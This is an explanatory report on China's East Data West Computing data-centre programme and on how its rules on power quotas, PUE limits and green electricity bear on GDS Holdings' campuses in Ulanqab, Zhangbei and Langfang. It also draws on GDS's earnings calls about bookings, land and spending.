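# GDS Holdings and China's East Data West Computing programme

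## What East Data West Computing is and where GDS's campuses lie

East Data West Computing (东数西算) is a Chinese state programme that steers new data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind online services and artificial intelligence (AI), towards eight regions. The government launched it in full in February 2022. GDS Holdings, one of China's largest independent data-centre operators, has campuses in three places relevant to the programme: Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, Zhangbei in northern Hebei province, and Langfang, a Hebei city between Beijing and Tianjin. The three places have different official status under the programme, which affects how easily an operator can get permission to use energy there.

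### Why the state wants data centres inland

Most of China's demand for computing is in the east, where its people and companies are concentrated but land and energy are scarce. Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022) reported that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, expected demand for computing power to grow by more than 20% a year. It also reported that a single very large data centre could use nearly 100 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 11 megawatts. Huld, in *Eastern Data, Western Computing*, adds that many eastern data centres ran on fossil fuels because they lacked renewable power nearby. Much of the north and west has spare land, wind and sunshine, and air cold enough to help cool data centres, but few local customers. The planners' solution is to send eastern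 users' data inland. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, places the programme fourth in a series of national transfer projects, after those for water, electricity and gas.

Officials also want the economic growth that comes with data centres. Groenewegen-Lau's *Oceans of data lift all boats* describes how Zhongwei, in the Ningxia region, relocated wolfberry and watermelon farmers to make room for an industrial park. The aim was to raise Ningxia's capacity from 30,000 server racks in 2020 to 720,000 in 2025.

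Tenants were less certain to follow. In *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进* (杨 and 何, 2022), Wang Jiandong, a planner at the State Information Center, said that filling empty racks in central and western cities was one of the programme's starting points. So the inland push was a response to vacancies as well as a shortage. Huld doubted that the programme would benefit operators in the short run, because margins were already thin, more building could cause oversupply, and the plan relied partly on demand that did not yet exist.

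### From guidance to hubs and clusters

Four central bodies issued the first guidance at the end of 2020: the NDRC, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the National Energy Administration. They proposed a single national system of data centres. An implementation plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, followed in May 2021. It named the eight regions that would become hubs and required them to submit building plans to the same four bodies.

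According to Data Center Dynamics, the hubs in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou were approved in December 2021. *Four national computing hubs set to foster growth* (Fan, 2022) reported on 17 February 2022 that the other four had been approved that month.

A hub is a whole region, and the planners want large data centres in much smaller areas inside it, called clusters. The May 2021 plan initially allowed up to two clusters in a hub that crosses provincial lines and one in a hub that is a single province or region. Ten were approved. The list below follows *国家“东数西算”枢纽节点绿色算力指数研究报告* (李, 王 and colleagues, 2024), a Tsinghua University index of how efficiently and cleanly each area runs its computing.

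| Hub | Approved | Clusters | Areas within the clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | February 2022 | Zhangjiakou | Huailai county, Zhangbei county, Xuanhua district |
| Yangtze River Delta | February 2022 | Yangtze River Delta demonstration zone; Wuhu | Qingpu (Shanghai), Wujiang (Suzhou), Jiashan (Jiaxing); Jiujiang and Yijiang districts, Wuwei city |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | February 2022 | Shaoguan | Shaoguan high-tech zone |
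| Chengdu-Chongqing | February 2022 | Tianfu; Chongqing | Shuangliu, Pidu, Jianyang; three zones of Chongqing |
| Guizhou | December 2021 | Gui'an | Gui'an electronic information park |
| Inner Mongolia | December 2021 | Horinger | Horinger New Area; Jining Big Data Industrial Park, in Ulanqab |
| Gansu | December 2021 | Qingyang | Xifeng data industry zone |
| Ningxia | December 2021 | Zhongwei | West Cloud Base, Zhongwei industrial park |

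The structure of eight hubs and ten clusters was still in place in June 2026, when the People's Government of Hunan Province published an account of a national monitoring platform in Shenzhen that covered them and some computing outside them.

The programme divides its hubs more by how much delay their work can tolerate than by strict geography. Jin (2022), in *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country's West*, counts five western hubs, including Chengdu-Chongqing in the south-west. The May 2021 plan, however, groups Chengdu-Chongqing with the three eastern hubs because it has many users and strong demand. Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou are to give priority to work that can wait: background processing, offline analysis, storage and backup. The plan intends work that needs a quick response, such as video calls or remote medicine, for clusters with a one-way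 network delay of about 20 milliseconds at most. It leaves the most urgent jobs, including high-frequency trading, to smaller data centres inside the cities, with a delay of 10 milliseconds.

AI falls on both sides of that line. Training builds a model by processing large amounts of data, often for weeks. No user is waiting for an answer, so the computers can be far from any city. Inference runs the finished model for users, and the plan lists it among the jobs for the 20-millisecond clusters. The plan does not mention training, but by 2024 Inner Mongolia's government was trying to attract training work under its own slogan, 东数西训 ("east data, west training").

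Distance is less of an obstacle than this division of labour suggests. 李 and colleagues put the delay between Horinger New Area and Beijing at about 10 milliseconds, which would be short enough for a lot of inference too.

### GDS as a landlord

William Wei Huang founded GDS and is still its chairman and chief executive. According to GDS Holdings' *Form 20-F* for 2024, its annual report to the US securities regulator, the oldest group company listed was established in September 2000 and the Cayman Islands parent in December 2006. The group is based in Shanghai, and its shares trade on Nasdaq in New York and on the Hong Kong exchange. A subsidiary of Temasek, the Singaporean state's investment company, is a controlling shareholder alongside Huang. GDS supplies the building, power and cooling, and customers install their own computers, including the chips. For some customers it builds and runs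 a data centre for their exclusive use and hands over the site when the contract ends. GDS counts a data centre as ready for service only once it has government approval to operate and a full supply of power.

A data centre's IT load is the electrical power its computers draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use, so the ideal is 1.0. 李 and colleagues describe an Alibaba data centre at Zhangbei that supports an IT load of 37 megawatts at an annual PUE just below 1.2. Fully loaded, it would draw about 44 megawatts, including about 7 for cooling and other overheads. Zhangbei's average temperature of 2.6°C helps keep the PUE low, because outside air can cool the machines on more than 300 days a year.

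Official Chinese figures often count capacity in "standard racks" of 2.5 kilowatts each. The Alibaba site has 3,000 physical racks but the load of 14,800 standard ones, so a rack count that doesn't specify the type can be very misleading about a site's size.

### Where the three campuses fall

Zhangbei is the simplest case because the Tsinghua list includes the whole county in the Zhangjiakou cluster, so a GDS campus anywhere in the county is inside it. The list agrees with Huld's summary of the February 2022 approval, which placed the cluster's first areas in three districts of Zhangjiakou city. At the end of 2023, the county had 11 working data-centre projects with 79,000 standard racks, 85% of them in use. Demand was largely spillover from Beijing.

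In Ulanqab, cluster status belongs to a park rather than the whole city. A circular from the general office of Inner Mongolia's government, 内蒙古自治区人民政府办公厅's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024), defines the Horinger cluster as Horinger New Area plus the Jining Big Data Industrial Park. GDS's Ulanqab campus has cluster status if its plot lies in that park. 李 and colleagues name Alibaba, Apple, the cloud company UCloud and the video company Kuaishou among the firms with data centres there, but not GDS. The omission is only weak evidence that GDS is elsewhere, because their list is open-ended and a building GDS leases out could easily be listed under its tenant's name.

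Under the circular, new data centres of 3,000 standard racks or more should in principle go inside the cluster, and projects that don't comply lose the region's support. Three thousand standard racks come to 7.5 megawatts, a fifth of the load of the Alibaba site at Zhangbei. Any new campus built for AI would exceed this threshold, so a developer building one outside the park would not get that support.

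Langfang, a city in Hebei, belongs to the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub but lies outside the hub's Zhangjiakou cluster. Hebei's computing plan, as 徐 and 路 (2024) reported it in a Chinese electronics newspaper, directs large and very large data centres to Zhangjiakou. It lists Langfang's airport economic zone among the places that should build supporting data centres "of moderate scale" as need arises. It also places Langfang in a corridor supplying computing for AI, which runs from Zhangjiakou and Langfang through Beijing to Tianjin. The province evidently wants capacity in Langfang, but in a secondary role. Such a site appeals to GDS because it is close to customers. GDS classes the areas in and around Beijing and six other large cities as established markets, which it previously called Tier 1 markets.

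### What the difference in status changes

A data centre in China needs a power quota, which is official permission to use a given amount of energy or power. The main benefit of being inside a cluster is that the May 2021 plan promises to help arrange energy quotas for qualifying projects there, but not for projects elsewhere in a hub. Ulanqab's city government also helps firms in the Jining park apply for separately listed energy quotas and gives their projects priority for land.

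Subsidy policy uses the boundary of the hub, which is wider than that of the cluster. Data Center Dynamics reported that local governments were instructed not to offer incentives, in principle, to data centres outside the hubs. Langfang is inside a hub, so it can still offer them. A national action plan of July 2024, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, then tightened the policy on clusters by giving them priority for new large and very large data centres. However, its target for the end of 2025 was for hub regions to hold at least 60% of the country's new computing power, and a building in Langfang counts towards that as much as one in Zhangbei.

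Under the rules as written, Zhangbei and the Jining park have the strongest claim to quota, and Langfang has a weaker one. A new large site elsewhere in Ulanqab would be the least likely to get support from its regional government. But nearly all of these rules contain the qualifier "in principle" or "as a priority". Cluster status therefore improves an operator's chances of getting a quota without guaranteeing one, and a site outside the clusters remains legal.

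The three places also lie along one of the planners' data routes. According to an NDRC explainer that Huld cites, data from the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub goes to the hubs in Inner Mongolia and Gansu. Langfang is close to the users, Zhangbei is in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub's cluster, and Ulanqab is just across the provincial border in the Inner Mongolia hub.

This fit does not prove that the programme brought GDS there. Companies were building in both northern locations before the map was complete. Apple's data centre in Ulanqab began operating in 2020, and in February 2022 Alibaba said it was already building in Zhangbei and Ulanqab. Inner Mongolia's hub approval dates from December 2021, so that month is the better dividing line for Ulanqab. The planners drew at least part of their map around existing data-centre towns, so a GDS campus in one of those towns is by itself weak evidence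 of state direction.

Qingyang, in Gansu, is a cleaner test because the planners added it as a new node. 杨 and 何 reported that GDS was among the companies that then came to inspect it and negotiate. By mid-June 2022, two state-owned carriers had gone further. China Mobile had finished the foundation piles for its data centre there, and China Telecom had started building.

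## State rules on power, efficiency, green electricity and chips

Data-centre developers in China face efficiency caps, renewable-power shares, siting preferences and advice on equipment, set out in documents whose legal force varies widely. The firmest control is the energy-conservation review, because a project that fails it cannot go ahead. Many of the other rules take effect through this review, in which officials check each project against current policy before approving its energy use. A national target can therefore become a condition for a particular building.

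### The energy-conservation review

The national rule, *Decree of the National Development and Reform Commission*, No. 31, covers all kinds of fixed-asset investment projects. According to LexisNexis China's *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025), it took effect on 1 September 2025 and bars construction of any project that skips or fails the energy conservation review. Inner Mongolia's implementing rules, *内蒙古自治区固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025), took effect the same day and apply to Ulanqab. Zhangbei and Langfang come under the same decree, but Hebei may divide the review work differently between levels of government.

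In Inner Mongolia, the level of government that decides on a project depends on the project's expected annual energy use, measured in tonnes of coal equivalent. One tonne is about 8,140 kilowatt-hours. The table converts the thresholds into IT load for a site that runs at full load all year with a PUE of 1.2.

| Annual energy use (tonnes of coal equivalent) | Approximate IT load | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
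| Under 1,000 | Under 0.8 MW | No separate review; the developer files a declaration |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.8 to 3.9 MW | County |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 3.9 to 7.7 MW | City |
| 10,000 or more | 7.7 MW or more | Regional government |
| 500,000 or more, in "key sectors" | About 160 MW or more | NDRC, in Beijing |

The top threshold uses a stricter conversion of roughly 0.3 kilograms of coal per kilowatt-hour, the amount a power station would burn to generate the electricity. The regional rules leave the list of key sectors to the NDRC, so they do not establish whether a very large AI campus would need approval from Beijing.

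A campus with 100 MW of IT load would use about 1,051 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year at a PUE of 1.2, or 129,000 tonnes of coal equivalent. The regional government would decide whether to approve it, as with nearly every other large data centre. Regional review begins at almost exactly 7.5 MW, the size from which Inner Mongolia wants new data centres built inside the cluster. The region's 2024 circular calls this steering towards the cluster "window guidance" (窗口指导), a term for official advice without formal legal force. Developers have good reason to follow it, because the same government decides whether they can build.

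The review runs as follows:

1. The developer writes an energy report or hires a specialist to do it. The report covers expected consumption, the sources of energy, equipment, carbon emissions and the effect on local energy and carbon targets. The developer also signs a statement that the report is accurate.
2. For a project that the region will decide, the city's review office submits a request and its own preliminary opinion, while the developer files the report through an online platform.
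3. If papers are missing, officials have three working days to list everything that needs correcting. If they miss that deadline, the application counts as accepted.
4. An outside technical body assesses the report within seven working days, not counting time the developer spends on revisions.
5. The authority approves or refuses the project within 12 working days, which it can extend by ten in complicated cases.

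A private developer needs approval before construction starts. If the authority refuses, the developer cannot build or operate anything it has already built. If it goes ahead anyway, local officials order it to stop and fix the problem by a deadline, and the government can ultimately close the site. Splitting a campus into smaller projects to get under a threshold is also an offence, and the authority revokes the approval.

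An approval lapses if construction doesn't start within two years, and a change of owner, location, scale or main equipment requires a new decision. The site must pass an inspection before it enters service. If its annual energy use or carbon emissions later exceed the approved level by 10%, officials order corrections. An approval is the closest thing in these rules to a power quota, because it ties a named developer to a particular place and amount of energy.

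The region can stop accepting project applications from a city that is badly behind on its energy and carbon targets, however efficient the proposed building. The state also uses access to power to favour particular projects, not just particular places. The July 2024 action plan tells local governments to speed up reviews of AI computing centres that belong to the state's national layout for AI, and to strengthen their power supply.

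### PUE limits

The hub approvals set conditions on efficiency and occupancy, reported at the time of the 2022 launch as a PUE no higher than 1.20 to 1.25 and at least 65% of racks in use. The reports generally gave a PUE limit of 1.20 for the western hubs, including Inner Mongolia, and 1.25 for the eastern ones, including Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei. By those figures, Ulanqab had to meet 1.20, and Zhangbei and Langfang 1.25. But 李 and colleagues give the requirement as below 1.3 for hubs and below 1.25 for clusters, which would put Langfang under a looser limit than Zhangbei.

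The July 2024 plan makes this disagreement much less important for new projects. By the end of 2025, data-centre projects in the hubs "must not" have a PUE above 1.2, while new large sites elsewhere should get down to 1.25. All three places are in hub regions, so a new GDS building in any of them must meet the 1.2 limit. Officials can enforce it through the stricter energy reviews set out in the same passage of the plan.

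The limit is not very hard to meet in the north. At the end of 2023, the average PUE was 1.21 in Ulanqab's Jining park, and 李 and colleagues give both 1.20 and 1.22 for Zhangbei. Langfang is warmer and has fewer hours when outside air can do the cooling, so the limit is harder to meet there.

Older data centres face looser efficiency standards than new ones. The Inner Mongolia circular calls for gradually removing data centres with an annual PUE above 1.5, and the July 2024 plan targets a national average below 1.5. The plan also proposes studying higher electricity prices for inefficient sites, including new ones that fall short of the advanced standard.

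Officials want to avoid more empty data centres, so they discourage new ones where occupancy is low. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies, called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where less than half the racks were in use. Under the stricter July 2024 plan, a city should in principle plan no new clusters or large data centres if its existing data centres have been open for at least a year and are less than 50% full overall. The Jining park was 67.5% full at the end of 2023, above both this threshold and the reported 65% condition. Horinger New Area, the other part of the same cluster, was 60.9% full, above the 50% threshold but below the 65% condition.

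Regulators also enforce efficiency rules at data centres already in operation. For 2026, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization required selected computing facilities to check themselves against energy standards and report by 11 September. Its inspection list includes building 2 of GDS's Pujiang data centre, though being listed doesn't imply a violation.

### What a lower PUE saves

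A data centre with a constant IT load of 100 MW draws 150 MW in total at a PUE of 1.50 and 125 MW at 1.25. The improvement saves 219 GWh a year, one-sixth of the site's original electricity use. Going from 1.25 to the current hub limit of 1.20 saves another 5 MW, or about 44 GWh a year.

These savings are all in overhead, such as cooling and losses in the power equipment. PUE does not measure how much useful work the computers do, and it can get worse when a site becomes more efficient. With 20 MW of overhead, the 100 MW site would have a PUE of 1.20. If it replaced its servers with ones that do the same work on 50 MW, and overhead fell only to 12 MW, its PUE would rise to 1.24 even though total consumption would drop from 120 MW to 62 MW.

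Data centres can differ much more in computing output per megawatt than in overhead. 李 and colleagues report 9.5 petaflops per megawatt in Horinger New Area and 106 at a small liquid-cooled centre in Chongqing. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. The two figures may not count the same kind of work, because AI chips do many simpler calculations. But even if the elevenfold gap is real, a PUE limit would not reflect it, because PUE measures only overhead. The July 2024 plan partly addresses this by requiring new and expanded data centres to use servers that meet energy-saving standards.

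PUE also does not measure where the electricity comes from. A site powered entirely by coal can have the same PUE as one powered entirely by wind, so the state has separate rules for green electricity.

### The 80% green-electricity requirement

In December 2023, five ministries issued guidance on the next stage of East Data West Computing. 李 and colleagues summarise it as calling for computing and green electricity to develop together. Under the July 2024 plan, new data centres in the hubs should get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources by the end of 2025.

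The plan sets 80% as a target for new sites, with no specific penalty for missing it. However, it makes a project's renewable-energy goals an important part of the energy review. The target can become binding on an individual site if the approval includes a commitment to 80%, because Inner Mongolia's rules allow officials to order corrections when the operator doesn't keep that commitment.

Inner Mongolia's wording is less clear. In a single sentence of its 2024 circular, the region offers data centres favourable policies, promises to keep power prices low and gives a green power share of at least 80%. This could mean that operators must reach 80% to get the benefits, or that the region is promising to make that much green power available.

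At the end of 2023, data centres in the Jining park got 47% of their electricity from renewable sources, according to 李 and colleagues. Green-power purchases supplied 37.9 percentage points of that, the operators' own wind and solar plants 7.1, and green certificates 2.0. Each certificate represents one megawatt-hour of renewable power supplied to the grid, and a data centre can buy it to count towards its green share. Apple's Ulanqab data centre was using 100% renewable energy, and China Mobile's in Hohhot, the regional capital, had gone from 41% in 2019 to 58% in 2022.

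The July 2024 plan encourages operators to buy both green power and green certificates. A site can therefore report a high annual share of renewable power while drawing ordinary grid power on a windless night, because the share is based on the operator's purchases over the whole year.

Green power could also help a developer get approval. China is moving from limits on total energy use to limits on carbon emissions, and Inner Mongolia's review rules list this shift as part of their purpose. 张's *节能降碳工作有了新版“施工图”* (2026) describes central guidance issued in 2026 as a comprehensive move in that direction. Under carbon limits, a megawatt-hour from wind uses far less of a local allowance than one from coal, which favours windy, sunny places such as Ulanqab and Zhangbei.

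### Direct lines from wind and solar plants

In an ordinary green-power purchase, a data centre takes electricity from the public grid and pays a wind or solar company to supply a matching amount. With direct supply (绿电直供), a wind or solar plant sends power to the data centre over a dedicated line. This makes the source easier to trace and, depending on grid charges, can make the power cheaper. The July 2024 plan encourages regions to try direct supply but does not require it.

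The main difficulty is matching variable generation to a load that hardly changes. A campus with 100 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.2 needs about 841 GWh of green power a year to cover 80% of its consumption. Supplying that from wind would take about 275 MW of turbines if they produced 35% of their theoretical maximum over the year. On a still evening those turbines might produce almost nothing, and the campus would have to get its 120 MW from batteries, other power plants or the grid.

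On-site solar panels contribute much less. 李 and colleagues describe a data centre at Zhongwei, in Ningxia, with 5.95 MW of panels that were expected to generate about 8.8 GWh a year. This averages only 1 MW, so the data centre also bought renewable power from elsewhere.

Inner Mongolia's circular supports direct supply together with grid-forming storage, batteries that can help keep a power system's voltage and frequency stable. It also encourages AI computing centres to sign multi-year contracts with renewable generators. The region will give the largest centres some allocation for new wind or solar capacity once they are running. To qualify, a project needs at least 10 billion yuan of fixed investment and more than 10,000 petaflops of computing power.

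Few projects are that big. Huanqiu's *中国大唐建设内蒙古自治区的首个国资央企“零碳”数据中心* describes a data centre that China Datang, a state-owned power company, was starting to build in Ulanqab. It was to cost 3.4 billion yuan and provide 6,000 petaflops, well short of both thresholds. Datang still planned to run it entirely on green electricity, with a PUE below 1.2.

The region has also approved wind and solar plants intended for data centres. China Daily's *Hohhot's new energy sector boosts industrial transformation* (2024) reported that the green-energy supply project for the Horinger cluster won approval at the end of 2023 and was under construction in spring 2024. At the end of 2023, data centres in Horinger New Area got only 5.6% of their electricity from their own renewable plants, compared with 41.4% from green-power purchases.

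Since then, national policy has linked power planning more closely with AI. The NDRC and the National Energy Administration's *关于推进“人工智能+”能源高质量发展的实施意见* (2025) set a goal of strengthening the basis for developing computing and electricity together by 2027. In April 2026 the two bodies issued the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026) with the industry ministry and the National Data Administration. According to GMT8 Press' *Four departments* (2026), the plan calls for officials to coordinate where large renewable-energy bases and national computing hubs are built. If they do, new power plants will be planned with data centres in mind, and operators will have less need to find spare supply themselves.

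### Chips and the national computing network

Official support for Chinese-made equipment goes back to the start of the programme. The May 2021 plan backed research on key hardware and software for large-scale data processing and promoted their widespread use. The industry ministry's 2023 plan encouraged operators of critical information infrastructure to use self-reliant storage devices, and it promoted Chinese-made components in flash-memory storage systems. These passages encourage domestic products but do not ban foreign processors.

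The power provisions of Inner Mongolia's 2024 circular also do not mention chip origin. They tie favourable treatment to the region's catalogue of strategic industries, green electricity and, for the largest AI centres, investment and computing power. A data centre in Ulanqab therefore gets no discount under these provisions for choosing Chinese chips, and any such discount would need another legal or administrative basis.

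A chip rule would affect GDS mostly through its customers, who choose and install their own computers. A customer that could no longer use its preferred chips might need a different amount of power or cooling, or might delay moving in. Either change would affect demand for GDS's buildings, even if the rule didn't apply to GDS.

The state is also trying to connect computers that different companies own. *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, an official plan for linking computing resources, describes one national node with regional and industry nodes beneath it. Providers would register their computing resources and receive standard identifiers, so that customers could find capacity and send jobs to it. The system would also collect operating information in real time for security monitoring. At GDS's campuses, tenants would usually register the computers.

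## What GDS's filings and earnings calls show

GDS publishes most of its figures for the company as a whole, so they are more useful for understanding its strategy than any one campus. According to StatementDog's transcript, *GDS Holdings Limited (GDS) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), William Huang told investors in August 2026 that the company had won new business in Ulanqab. He did not name a tenant there or give a size. Neither he nor his colleagues mentioned Zhangbei or Langfang on that call or the two before it.

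### Who uses and owns the campuses

In its 2024 annual report, GDS Holdings counts data centres as "self-developed" even if it will eventually hand them over to customers, so its name on a campus does not show that it will keep the site. Tenants are also hard to identify, because a customer can ask an intermediary to sign the contract in its place.

A remote GDS campus probably depends on one or a few very large tenants. The best clue is an exchange in AllMind's *Q4 2025 GDS Holdings Ltd Earnings Call*, a transcript of the March 2026 call. Gokul Hariharan of J.P. Morgan recalled that GDS's earlier build-to-suit projects had become "very customer specific" and asked whether the new remote locations would be the same. Huang replied that the three largest AI companies in China were driving most new demand. Daniel Newman, the chief financial officer, added that contracts for this kind of business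 ran for seven to ten years, mostly ten. The exchange does not establish who the tenants are in Ulanqab or Zhangbei.

GDS seems to intend to own most of what it builds next. In StatementDog's *GDS Holdings Limited (GDS) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Huang described buying land from the government specifically for GDS data centres. When an analyst on that call asked about joint-venture investors, Newman listed operating cash flow, sales of finished data centres and cash in hand, and mentioned development partnerships only as a further option. These remarks are little evidence of who owns the older campuses.

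Owning the site also avoids the risk from fixed lease terms, which has already cost GDS money. In its *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026), GDS reported writing down the value of its data centres by 1.56 billion yuan, which it blamed on falling prices together with fixed lease terms at sites in rented buildings.

### The turn to new markets

In August 2025 Huang expected the coming AI demand to be mainly for inference, which would need large sites close to the biggest cities. StatementDog's *GDS Holdings Ltd (GDS) 2025 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2025) records that GDS then held about 900 MW of "powered land" in and around its established markets, including sites near Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Langfang fits that strategy well. But AI orders were slow because customers had not decided between imported and Chinese chips, a period Huang called "wait and see". The strategy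 had changed little by the next call, in November. Roadshowing's *万国数据 (09698.HK、GDS.US) 2025年第三季度业绩电话会* (2025) summarises it as still based on 900 MW of powered land and a focus on the largest cities.

By the March 2026 call, four months later, GDS was planning on a much larger scale. Huang described a 3 GW pipeline in Horinger, Zhongwei and Shaoguan, alongside 700 MW of powered land in established markets. He pointed out that all three places were in official national hubs, but he explained the timing by saying that Chinese chip suppliers were catching up and US export policy had changed. The programme seems to have influenced GDS's choice of locations, while chip supply determined the timing of the expansion.

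Huang expected 65% to 70% of new business to go to the new markets, but in the first half of 2026 they took only around half of the 470 MW of bookings. The other half, about 235 MW, went to established markets, so GDS is still winning business there too. Huang named Ulanqab, Horinger and Shaoguan as sources of the new-market bookings, while GDS was still negotiating with customers for Zhongwei.

GDS lists Ulanqab and Horinger separately, although the official Horinger cluster includes a park in Ulanqab. The company's labels are geographical and do not show whether its Ulanqab campus is inside the cluster.

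The forecasts behind this expansion depend on Chinese chips. Huang said on the first-quarter call that the 2026 forecast for customers moving in assumed no imported chips, and that imports might add to it. This protects the forecast from a change in US export rules but leaves it exposed to any shortfall at Chinese chipmakers. When a Morgan Stanley analyst asked in August whether GDS's contracts would protect its revenue if chips arrived late, Newman said that every contract had a fixed date for GDS to deliver the capacity, but that the period for moving in afterwards varied. GDS calls its bookings take-or-pay commitments, so a customer with no chips should still have to pay eventually, but Newman did not say how soon.

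### Training and inference

The state plan assigns the western hubs work that is not time-sensitive, and Inner Mongolia has sought AI training in particular. In March, Huang said that the workload in all three new markets was mainly training, but also some inference. In August he said that the new markets would host both (the transcript prints "influence" for "inference"). The two statements are compatible, and he gave no figure in either, although a Jefferies analyst had asked for the split.

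Huang estimated that customers were using about half of the capacity they were moving into for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work, and half for ordinary processors. GPUs might take a slightly larger share in 2027. This split doesn't show how much capacity is for training models and how much is for running them, because the same GPUs can do both.

Besides network delay, customers' existing cloud regions are a reason to keep inference in the east. In August 2025 Huang also expected customers to put inference inside the cloud regions they already operated, where it would be easier to run alongside their existing systems. If so, remote campuses could take on more inference as cloud companies extend their regions to those sites. The Ulanqab campus's location alone is therefore not enough to classify it as a training site.

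### From land to a power quota

Over three calls, Huang has explained how GDS gets permission to use power. A local government first decides which companies may buy land, based on their track record, finances and customer backing. GDS then buys the land, and the authorities grant a power quota as customers commit to the site. To get the quota, GDS applies to the municipal government, then the provincial planning authority, and finally the central government.

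Huang mentioned customers twice in this sequence, before the land purchase and again before the quota. The first step may require only serious interest from customers and the second a signed contract, but he did not make that distinction.

His account also gives Beijing a bigger role than Inner Mongolia's written rules do. This may be because GDS's customers are planning single gigawatt-scale computing clusters, several times the threshold at which the NDRC reviews projects in certain sectors. Central officials may also be rationing large AI projects in ways that the published review rules do not describe. Either way, a developer would need political support at three levels before it could use all of a large site. The transcript of Huang's answer is garbled in places, so the order of the authorities is more reliable than the details.

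He also has a reason to make the process sound difficult, because investors have more reason to value GDS's position if officials favour established companies, as he says they do. In March he said western China had about 30 GW of power available for future growth, which he called limited. On the same call, Newman estimated the market at around 3 GW a year. At that rate 30 GW would last about a decade, so the harder part may be getting permission and a connection at a particular site.

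### Why 4 GW of land is not 4 GW of power

By the first-quarter call, GDS had secured a land bank of nearly 4 GW, an estimate of what it could eventually build on its sites. GDS described some of the land, mainly near the large cities, as already "powered". In the new markets, GDS generally gets the power quota after it has a customer, so it can secure land there before it secures power.

GDS gave a fuller breakdown for mid-2026. In the table, occupied capacity is total bookings minus the backlog, which is capacity that customers have booked but do not yet pay for.

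| Category | Capacity | What GDS has |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted | About 3,000 MW | Sites it could develop, mostly in new markets, with no booking or reservation |
| Reserved | 600 MW | Capacity it is holding for particular customers, who have made no binding commitment to it |
| Booked | Over 2,000 MW | Binding commitments |
| Backlog, part of booked | 757 MW | Capacity it still has to deliver, or that customers are still moving into |
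| Occupied, part of booked | Roughly 1,250 MW | Capacity that customers are using and paying for |

Only the data centre capacity in the last row is earning GDS its normal revenue, and that row covers the whole company, including its many data centres in and around Shanghai, Beijing and other large cities.

Reservations are firmer than expressions of interest. Newman said in August that they are part of the same signed agreement as a booking, in which the customer commits to a first phase and GDS holds more of the site for later phases. Huang said customers had taken up all of their reservations over the previous 12 to 18 months. But demand was rising throughout, so this does not show what customers would do in a downturn.

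Customers take a long time to move into the capacity they book. GDS booked 470 MW in the first half of 2026, while customers moved into a net 145 MW. Its backlog rose from 450 MW to 757 MW, which is 18 MW short of the 775 MW that adding bookings and subtracting net move-ins would give. The difference is probably space that departing customers gave up, which the net figure subtracts.

Newman assumes that a building takes about four quarters to build and that the customer takes another four to move in. A building booked in June 2026 might therefore open in mid-2027 and fill up by mid-2028. He forecast that customers would move into only another 90 MW in the second half of 2026, mostly because orders in 2025 were smaller. He expected the total for 2027 to be more than double that for 2026, with most of it in the second half of the year. Much of GDS's shift to the new markets so far therefore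 consists of contracts and construction sites.

### What GDS plans to spend

On the first-quarter call, Huang said GDS was prepared to invest 30 to 50 billion yuan over three years. The range follows from a target of 500 to 800 MW of new bookings a year and a cost of about 20 million yuan per megawatt. At that cost, 50 billion yuan would build 2.5 GW, well short of the nearly 4 GW that GDS says its land could hold. GDS has since raised its 2026 booking target to 1 GW, so its spending could exceed the original range.

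This budget is a useful check on investment announcements for a single city. For example, a plan to invest more than 30 billion yuan in Ulanqab alone would pay for about 1.5 GW and use up the company's entire three-year budget at the low end of its range. It would be plausible only if it ran for much longer, included the tenants' own computers or counted investment by other companies. GDS gave no separate budget for Ulanqab on its 2026 calls.

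GDS expects to borrow about 60% of the cost of new projects, mainly from Chinese banks. It estimates that its backlog will earn 2.2 million yuan per megawatt a year before interest, tax and depreciation, or 11% of the building cost. Newman said returns were similar in new and established markets. Rents are lower in the remote locations, so costs there must be lower too. He also said like-for-like building costs had fallen by about 15% in three years, mostly because electrical and mechanical equipment had become cheaper.

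Numbers from the calls need checking against GDS's written announcements where possible. AllMind prints parallel versions of the March call that differ on whether GDS planned to spend 9 billion yuan or 9 billion dollars in 2026. The company's announcement confirms that it was yuan. One version also misspells Horinger as "Hollinger", which could confuse readers who don't know the region. In the first-quarter transcript, Newman subtracts 24 billion yuan of debt from a 40 billion yuan programme and gets 14 billion instead of 16 billion.

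### The November results

GDS changed its spending forecast twice during 2026. In March, Newman said he did not expect to revise the figure of 9 billion yuan. GDS raised it to about 10 billion in its *Announcement of the Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), citing strong sales. *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company cut it to 8.5 billion on 25 November.

羅尚沛, a director at Galaxy Securities, argued in Now Finance's *降資本支出指引 萬國數據前景差？* (2026) that the cut was a sign of weaker demand, because large technology companies were building more of their own data centres and needed GDS less. The construction figures do not fit that explanation. Sean reports that GDS expected to carry out about 12 billion yuan of building work in 2026 but to pay suppliers roughly 3.5 billion yuan of that later. The area under construction was 2.6 times what it had been a year earlier, and customers had already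 committed to 91.3% of it. The cut therefore delayed payments without reducing construction. His argument may matter more for later years, because large tenants can decide to build for themselves.

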